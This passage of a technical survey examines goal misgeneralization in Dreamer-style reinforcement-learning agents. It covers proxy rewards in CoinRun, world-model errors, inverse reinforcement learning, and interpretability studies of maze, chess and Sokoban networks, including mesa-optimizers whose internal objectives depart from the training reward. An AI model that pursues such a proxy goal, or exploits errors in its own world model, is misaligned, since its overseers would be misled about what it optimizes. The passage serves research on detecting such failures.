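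The dynamics model can also learn a shortcut from the agent's own habits. *AnyGoal* (2026) tests whether world models can predict what happens when an agent with a new goal combines familiar states and actions in unfamiliar ways. A range of models had difficulty with this, even when the training data covered the relevant states and actions separately. In CoinRun, a model trained only on characters running right might predict that the character moves right whatever button the agent presses. An actor trained inside such a model could hardly learn to turn back for a coin, and a planner using the model would be misled too.

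Imagination becomes more useful once the recorded games include a few in which the coin has been moved from its usual place. If these make up 2% of the records, a batch of 2,500 starting points, the number used in the first Dreamer, would include about 50 from them. Engineers could raise that to 1,250 by deliberately choosing more starting points from those games, without playing another game. The reward head would also have some examples of moved coins being collected, because a character running right hits many of them by accident.

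Engineers don't need to know the proxy goal in advance to find these starting points. They could run a planner from many recorded states, compare its predicted return with the actor's, and train the actor from the states where the gap is widest. This would be regret-based training with the amortization gap as the estimate of regret. It could help where the highest return so far is a poor guide to what is achievable, as in the key world, because a planner may find a good plan that the agent has never carried out. Abdel Sadek and colleagues list world models, including Dreamer's, as one possible source of varied training situations, but their experiments used ordinary grid worlds.

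A weakness of the method is that the widest gaps may be in states where the planner exploits an error in the world model, which the actor would then practise exploiting too. Checking a sample of the planner's successes in the real game would catch some of these cases, and a network that rejects unreachable states might too.

When the recordings never show the coin away from the wall, engineers could create such examples by pasting the coin elsewhere in a recorded image and starting imagination from there. ACCEL's edits could prevent goal misgeneralization even when the original training set had no distinguishing levels, but the grid world supplied the true reward for every edited level. In Dreamer, the reward head would have to predict that reward without having been trained on any image of a coin away from the wall. The actor can learn to follow the coin if the reward head has learned to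 reward the coin, but if it has learned to reward the wall, every edited level gives the actor more practice at running past the coin.

Random distortion is a less targeted option. *Do Agents Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2024) proposes three ways to make imagined trajectories more like human dreams, by corrupting them or adding hallucinated content, to help agents generalize better from limited experience. These distortions could make an actor rely less on small visual details. They would separate the coin from the wall only if they happened to move one without the other, and the reward head would still have to score the distorted trajectory.

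The most reliable way to correct a reward head is to collect real experience in which the coincidence no longer holds. Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, rewarded an agent for actions that exposed errors in its causal model of a grid world. The resulting data produced better causal models than data from random behaviour or from an agent pursuing the ordinary task. But if a game always places the coin beside the wall, an agent can't collect such data until someone builds a level with the coin elsewhere.

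## Studies that look inside trained policies and world models

Engineers can find out what an agent pursues by testing it in an unusual level or, if they have its networks, by examining those. A Dreamer agent has several networks, so they can test its reward head on chosen states, simulate its actor inside the world model, compare the actor's actions with a planner's, or infer a reward from the actor's behaviour. They can also probe and edit the actor's activations, the numbers it computes between input and action. Work on activations has produced the most detailed results so far, but on policies that never trained in a learned world model.

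### Testing the reward head on chosen states

This method needs the reward head, the encoder and a supply of scenes. Wan and colleagues used it to map the predicted reward at every position of the simulated arm. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) maps a planner's cost in a similar way. It renders a ball at every legal position, computes the cost of each image relative to a goal image, and compares the resulting map with a map of the shortest legal path to the goal. Errors in the dynamics model can't distort such a map, because every state on it comes from a rendered image, not a prediction.

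Dreamer's latent state includes memory, so a single image doesn't fully determine it. Engineers also have to supply a plausible history, or they may be testing the reward head on a state the agent could never be in. Searching the latent space for the highest-scoring states makes this worse, because many of them may not correspond to any real scene. Even a perfect map of the reward head's scores would show only what training rewarded.

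### Simulating the actor in its world model

Engineers can start a trained Dreamer from any recorded state and let it act in imagination, as it did during training. The decoder turns the predicted states into images that a person can watch. If the character runs past the coin in these images, the engineers have a warning without playing a real level.

The simulation inherits the world model's errors, which can be large even in an agent that does well. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and a planning agent called LeWM on a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a two-jointed arm. They gave each world model a recorded sequence of actions and measured

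LRC(H) = R²(latent state encoded from the real observations at step H, latent state predicted for step H)

LRC stands for latent rollout consistency. R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so a perfect model scores 100% at every H. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even when their LRC was very low only a few steps ahead. On the cart task, all three models' predictions from images diverged from the real trajectory within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds.

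The recorded actions came from a random policy, so this test included many situations that a trained actor would avoid. Predictions may be better along the actor's own path. A low LRC also isn't always harmful, since in a control experiment, a planner with exact dynamics and a noisy encoder could still earn high rewards after its LRC had collapsed.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the policy and value networks may contain predictive information that makes up for the dynamics model's errors. If so, a simulation will be wrong about the actor in exactly the situations where the actor compensates for the model.

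In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) froze the world models of DreamerV3 and four other agents and let an outside policy, trained on the real game, play inside them. In DreamerV3's model the ball disappeared, and other models reversed the ball's direction for no reason or failed to respond to the player's actions. The same models produced consistent-looking games when each agent's own policy played. Engineers who watch only the agent's own imagined games may trust the model too much, especially if they want to know what happens after something unusual.

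The flaws mattered when a new policy had to learn from scratch inside the frozen model. DreamerV3's original policy averaged −5.5 points in real Pong and the new one −20.9, where −21 is the lowest possible score. The new policies did worse than the originals in 23 of 26 Atari games. Lu and colleagues trained each agent only once, and their original DreamerV3 policy was already losing at Pong. But the result limits the hope, raised by Sekar and colleagues' experiments, that engineers can always train a new actor in an old world model. Sekar and colleagues' agent had first explored widely, whereas these models were trained mostly on data from their own policies.

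One remedy is to replay the actor's real episodes through the world model, see how many steps ahead its predictions stay accurate, and ignore anything simulated beyond that point. This works less well for rare situations missing from the recordings.

### Comparing the actor with a planner

Engineers can also run a planner alongside the actor and treat a large amortization gap as a warning. This requires the world model, the reward head, usually the critic, and enough compute.

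A false alarm is likely whenever the planner ranks the options badly, as MuZero's breadth-first search did. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) measured this ranking in planners that use a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the type of world model LeCun favours, which predicts latent states without reconstructing images. For each of 30 scenes, it scored 64 random action sequences with the planner's cost and then ran them all in the simulator. The rank correlation between predicted and real costs, which would be 1 if both put the sequences in the same order, was −0.02 for a plain model, no better than chance, and 0.84 for an improved one. A variant that ranked the sequences even better than the improved model succeeded 7.8 percentage points less often when it planned, so a good ranking of random sequences doesn't guarantee good plans.

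*Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) compared each plan's predicted cost with the cost of its actual outcome, both measured in the model's latent space. The rank correlation was about 0.4 for its improved models and 0.16 for a plain one. A planner this unreliable would often disagree with a good actor. The figures don't carry over to Dreamer, because these costs measure distance to a goal image rather than predicted reward, but engineers could run the same check on Dreamer's reward head before blaming the actor for a disagreement.

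### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers from an agent's behaviour a reward that would explain it. It needs only recordings of that behaviour and an assumption about how competent the agent is, not access to the networks. If a mouse in a maze keeps taking detours that end at cheese, a reward for cheese is a good guess.

Several rewards always fit, however. The simplest is a reward of 0 everywhere, under which all behaviour is equally good. Others come from adding a bonus that cancels out. Take any reward R, give each state s an arbitrary bounded number Φ(s), and define

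R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the state that follows action a. Over an endless trajectory from s₀, the added terms come to

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every policy's return from s₀ changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. One observer could conclude that the mouse likes cheese, and another that it likes each step towards cheese and dislikes each step away. No behaviour of a perfectly competent mouse would show which observer is right. This ambiguity is mostly harmless for prediction, because the same actions are also best under both rewards in a new maze.

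Rewards that agree only in the recorded situations, such as one for the coin and one for the last room in the corridor, are more dangerous. More recordings of the same kind don't help tell them apart, but Dreamer's world model can supply some situations where the candidate rewards conflict, if it predicts those situations correctly. An agent that lacks skill can also appear to have a different goal.

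### Probing and editing activations

A probe is a small model, often just a weighted sum, trained to predict something from a network's activations, such as the position of a coin. If it succeeds on new examples, the activations contain that information in a readable form, but the network may not use it. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026), probes predicted the state of a block-pushing task about equally well from four world models (R² differed by less than 0.03), but planning with those models succeeded anywhere from 49% to 93% of the time.

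Editing is a stronger test, in which the experimenter changes the activations thought to represent something and checks whether the output changes as expected. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, used both techniques on the world models of two agents, IRIS and DIAMOND, which play the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Linear probes could read object positions and the score, and shifting the activations along the probes' directions changed the models' predictions accordingly. The experiments do not show how a policy would use these representations.

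For policies themselves, the best evidence comes from a maze, a chess engine and a puzzle game.

### A maze network with a movable target

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to guide a mouse through a maze to cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 region at the top right of the maze. When the cheese is placed elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes goes to the top-right corner instead.

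Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. They predicted the mouse's choice from three distances: from the cheese to the corner, and from the split to the cheese both in steps and in a straight line. The predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The mouse's choice therefore depends partly on the layout, and neither "it seeks the cheese" nor "it seeks the corner" describes it adequately. The straight-line distance mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps, although an efficient route-finder would ignore it because the straight line may go through walls.

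About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16. In 11 of these grids, high values appeared where the cheese was. To test whether the network uses these 11 grids, Mini and colleagues replaced their values with those from another maze. When the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, the mouse's most likely action at the split changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the action changed in only 11%.

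Setting a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value often made the mouse go to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. This worked best for places near the route to the top right corner and failed for many others. Editing all 11 grids worked slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

Mini and colleagues describe these grids as representations of a goal. A more modest reading is that the edit makes the network respond as if the cheese were somewhere else, so the mouse still looks for cheese but in a different place. Even so, a network that had only learned fixed responses to familiar mazes would be unlikely to head for an arbitrary place because one number changed.

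### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally searches through possible moves, guided by a neural network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without the search. The network has 109 million parameters in 15 layers and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. It learned by imitating the results of searches that an earlier version had run, which makes it a distilled planner and means it had better-informed examples than Dreamer's actor gets.

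Jenner and colleagues selected 22,500 puzzles, each with a single winning line, that this network solved and a weaker network didn't. For each puzzle, they slightly altered the position so that the winning move no longer worked. They then ran the network on the original position but replaced the activations of one square, at one layer, with those from the altered position. If this lowered the probability the network gave to the right move, that square must have carried information the network used.

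In the tenth layer, swapping the square where the player's second move would end lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. The average was 0.55 for the most important of the unrelated squares. One component often passed information from the square of the second move back to the square of the first. Setting a single number in that component to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could predict the player's second move, two turns ahead, with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

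These experiments followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they couldn't show whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found some evidence that it does. In puzzles with two promising lines, disrupting the squares of one line often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found traces of moves up to seven turns ahead, though the probes detected the seventh poorly. The network looked ahead much more strongly in some types of position than in others.

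Finding look-ahead in a network isn't enough to predict its choices. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move the same network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the right move ranked first at some middle layer but not in the final output. They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and still found look-ahead. The network usually replaced a forcing move, often a sacrifice, with a quiet one.

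Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safe play. When they changed the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved, so the caution sometimes helps.

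This is the closest case so far to a policy departing from its objective while the objective is right. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates the network's training targets on the forgotten puzzles, and it put 93.1% of its weight on the right move on average. Leela's value head, which acts as a critic, rated the position after the right move above the position after the network's choice in 97.0% of cases. An engineer who read the value head or ran the search would have expected the right move, seen the policy play a different one, and so caught the mistake. The full engine also solves these puzzles if it searches long enough.

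It is less clear that the network has a rival goal. Its errors are skewed in a consistent direction, which imprecision alone wouldn't explain. But a habit of caution that works in ordinary games would skew them the same way, so these experiments can be explained without assuming that the network pursues safety as an end.

### Plans in Sokoban agents

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers have studied DRC, a model-free agent that plays it well. It has no separate world model, but its three recurrent layers each run three times before every move, and it carries its memory from one move to the next.

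*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* used probes to read, for each square of the board, which way the agent would next step onto it and which way it would next push a box off it. Together, the readings formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent replaced those that turned out to be blocked. The routes became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving.

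To test whether the routes guide the agent, the researchers built levels with a short and a long way round. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route and the pattern for the right direction to the start of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the agent itself took the long way in 98.8% of attempts and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random patterns of the same size.

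*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar agent on harder levels. A probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, and editing the network's activations along the probe's directions changed the next push as intended about half the time. Another probe predicted the agent's own movements fairly well, but editing along its directions worked only 7% of the time. The network held that information, but its behavior evidently didn't depend much on it, at least in that form. When the experimenters stopped forcing a bad plan on the agent, it usually formed and followed a better one.

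They looked for a value attached to each candidate plan and didn't find one, so they concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search by comparing complete plans. A follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), traced the mechanism in the weights:

1. The network marks the first squares of possible paths next to boxes and targets.
2. Some of its weights extend each path by a square or so at a time, in the direction that a push would move the box. These weights amount to part of a learned world model.
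3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it.
4. Where two paths compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

Of the network's 96 memory channels, 59 hold these paths. Erasing what those 59 channels carried over from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. To test whether the larger drop came only from erasing more channels, the experimenters also erased 37 path channels chosen at random, which still lowered the share by 41.3%.

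The follow-up concludes that the agent is a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that itself optimizes for an objective. This conclusion is reasonable but debatable under Hubinger and colleagues' definition. The network generates alternatives and chooses among them, but the strengths of its paths only roughly resemble a score, and its objective isn't written out anywhere as clearly as it is in a planner.

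Those strengths also differ from the training reward. The agent lost 0.1 points per step in training, but a path's strength doesn't depend on its length. The agent usually takes the shorter path because that path connects box and target sooner and then suppresses the longer one. The experimenters used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths, the opposite of what someone who knew only the reward would have predicted. The difference is harmless in Sokoban, but it shows that a policy's internal standard can match the reward in most levels and depart from it in a few.

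### Habits, targets or search

A policy without an external planner can evidently contain more than habits. The maze network represents a target and steers towards it, apparently without comparing plans. Leela's network works out future moves, and the Sokoban agent builds and revises routes. But each of these networks is a mixture, and a habit can still determine the final action in a network that contains a goal or a search. The maze mouse's choice of target depends on how close the cheese looks, and caution can override Leela's look-ahead.

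How much of this applies to Dreamer is uncertain, because the studies of policies and the studies of world models have not yet met.

| Study | Agent | How the policy learned | Part examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini and colleagues | Maze network | From real trials, without a model | Policy |
| Jenner and colleagues, Cruz, Sandmann and colleagues | Leela | From the results of search | Policy |
| *Interpreting Emergent Planning*, Taufeeque and colleagues | Sokoban agents | From real trials, without a model | Policy |
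| Lu and colleagues | DreamerV3 and four others | Mostly in imagination | World model |
| Zhang | IRIS and DIAMOND | In imagination | World model |
| Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider | DreamerV3, TD-MPC2, LeWM | In imagination, beside a planner, or no policy | World model |

There seems to be no comparable study of a Dreamer actor's activations. The first Dreamer's small actor has much less room for an internal search than the Sokoban network, which uses nine layers of computation per move and whose memory is trained for acting. Leela looks ahead without memory, but it has 15 large layers.

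A target would be much easier for the actor to learn if the world model already represented it. If Dreamer's latent state contains object positions in as readable a form as Zhang found in other world models, the actor only has to steer towards one of them. Engineers could test this by editing the coin's position in the latent state. The actor, the reward head and the critic all take that state as input, so one edit would show whether the outputs of all three change with the coin's position. If the actor kept running right while the predicted reward moved with the coin, that would be good evidence that the actor has a goal, or at least a habit, that the reward head doesn't contain.

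### Three kinds of agent

Dreamer falls between a model-free agent and one that plans every action in how much an outsider can find out.

| Method | Model-free policy | Dreamer-style agent | Agent that plans every action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the objective | Usually only a critic | Reward head and critic, which shaped the actor | Reward head or cost, which ranks the current options |
| Simulate behaviour | Needs an outside simulator | Uses its own world model | Each plan is already a simulation |
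| Compare with a planner | Needs a model and an objective from elsewhere | Uses its own parts | Can compare with a longer search |
| Infer a reward | Possible but ambiguous | Same, with imagined situations to separate candidates | Same, but rarely necessary |
| Probe and edit | Policy | Policy and world model | World model and any policy that proposes plans |

Dreamer is easier to inspect than a model-free agent, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. Anyone with a good simulator can watch a model-free policy in thousands of unusual situations, and a video game is itself a better simulator than any learned model of it. Dreamer's world model is most useful where no simulator exists, as with many robots, but that is also where the model is hardest to check. The Sokoban work also shows that researchers can read the plans of a model-free policy, though doing so took several papers for one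 small network in one simple game, and the methods relied on the board's squares matching up neatly with the network's activations.

A planner offers something that neither of the others has, a record of the options it considered and the score it gave each one. *PhyLatent* (2026) shows how to use such a record. It takes failed attempts by a robot arm to move a cube, restores the simulator to the moment of a bad decision and carries out candidate plans that the planner had scored. Each plan then has two costs:

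predicted cost = (distance from the predicted final state to the goal)²

realized cost = (distance from the encoded real outcome to the goal)²

If a plan's predicted cost is low and its realized cost is high, the world model predicted the outcome wrongly. If both are low and the cube is still in the wrong place, the cost function is wrong. Engineers can reconstruct a similar record for Dreamer by running a planner afterwards, but it wouldn't show how the actor made its decision, because the actor didn't use that planner.

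Records like these make it easier to trace a bad decision to one component, but they help interpretability less than the forum post on LeCun's design predicted. They don't make latent states readable on their own. When the recorded costs are uncorrelated with real outcomes, as in the plain JEPA model, the record explains the agent's choice without making its goal any clearer.

Dreamer's designers dropped the search to save computation, but it may be possible to save computation and still keep a record of the search. Sommer and Schilling trained a network called RP1 to improve plans using 9 imagined sequences per decision, where the strongest conventional planner in their comparison used 9,000. RP1 receives the current plan, the critic's score for where it ends, and how changing each action would change that score. It never sees the state or the goal directly, so everything it learns about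 the current task comes through the critic. Its weights could still hold a general bias towards certain plans, but this design makes it hard for them to store a habit such as "in this corridor, go to the last room". Engineers can also read the critic's score at every step.
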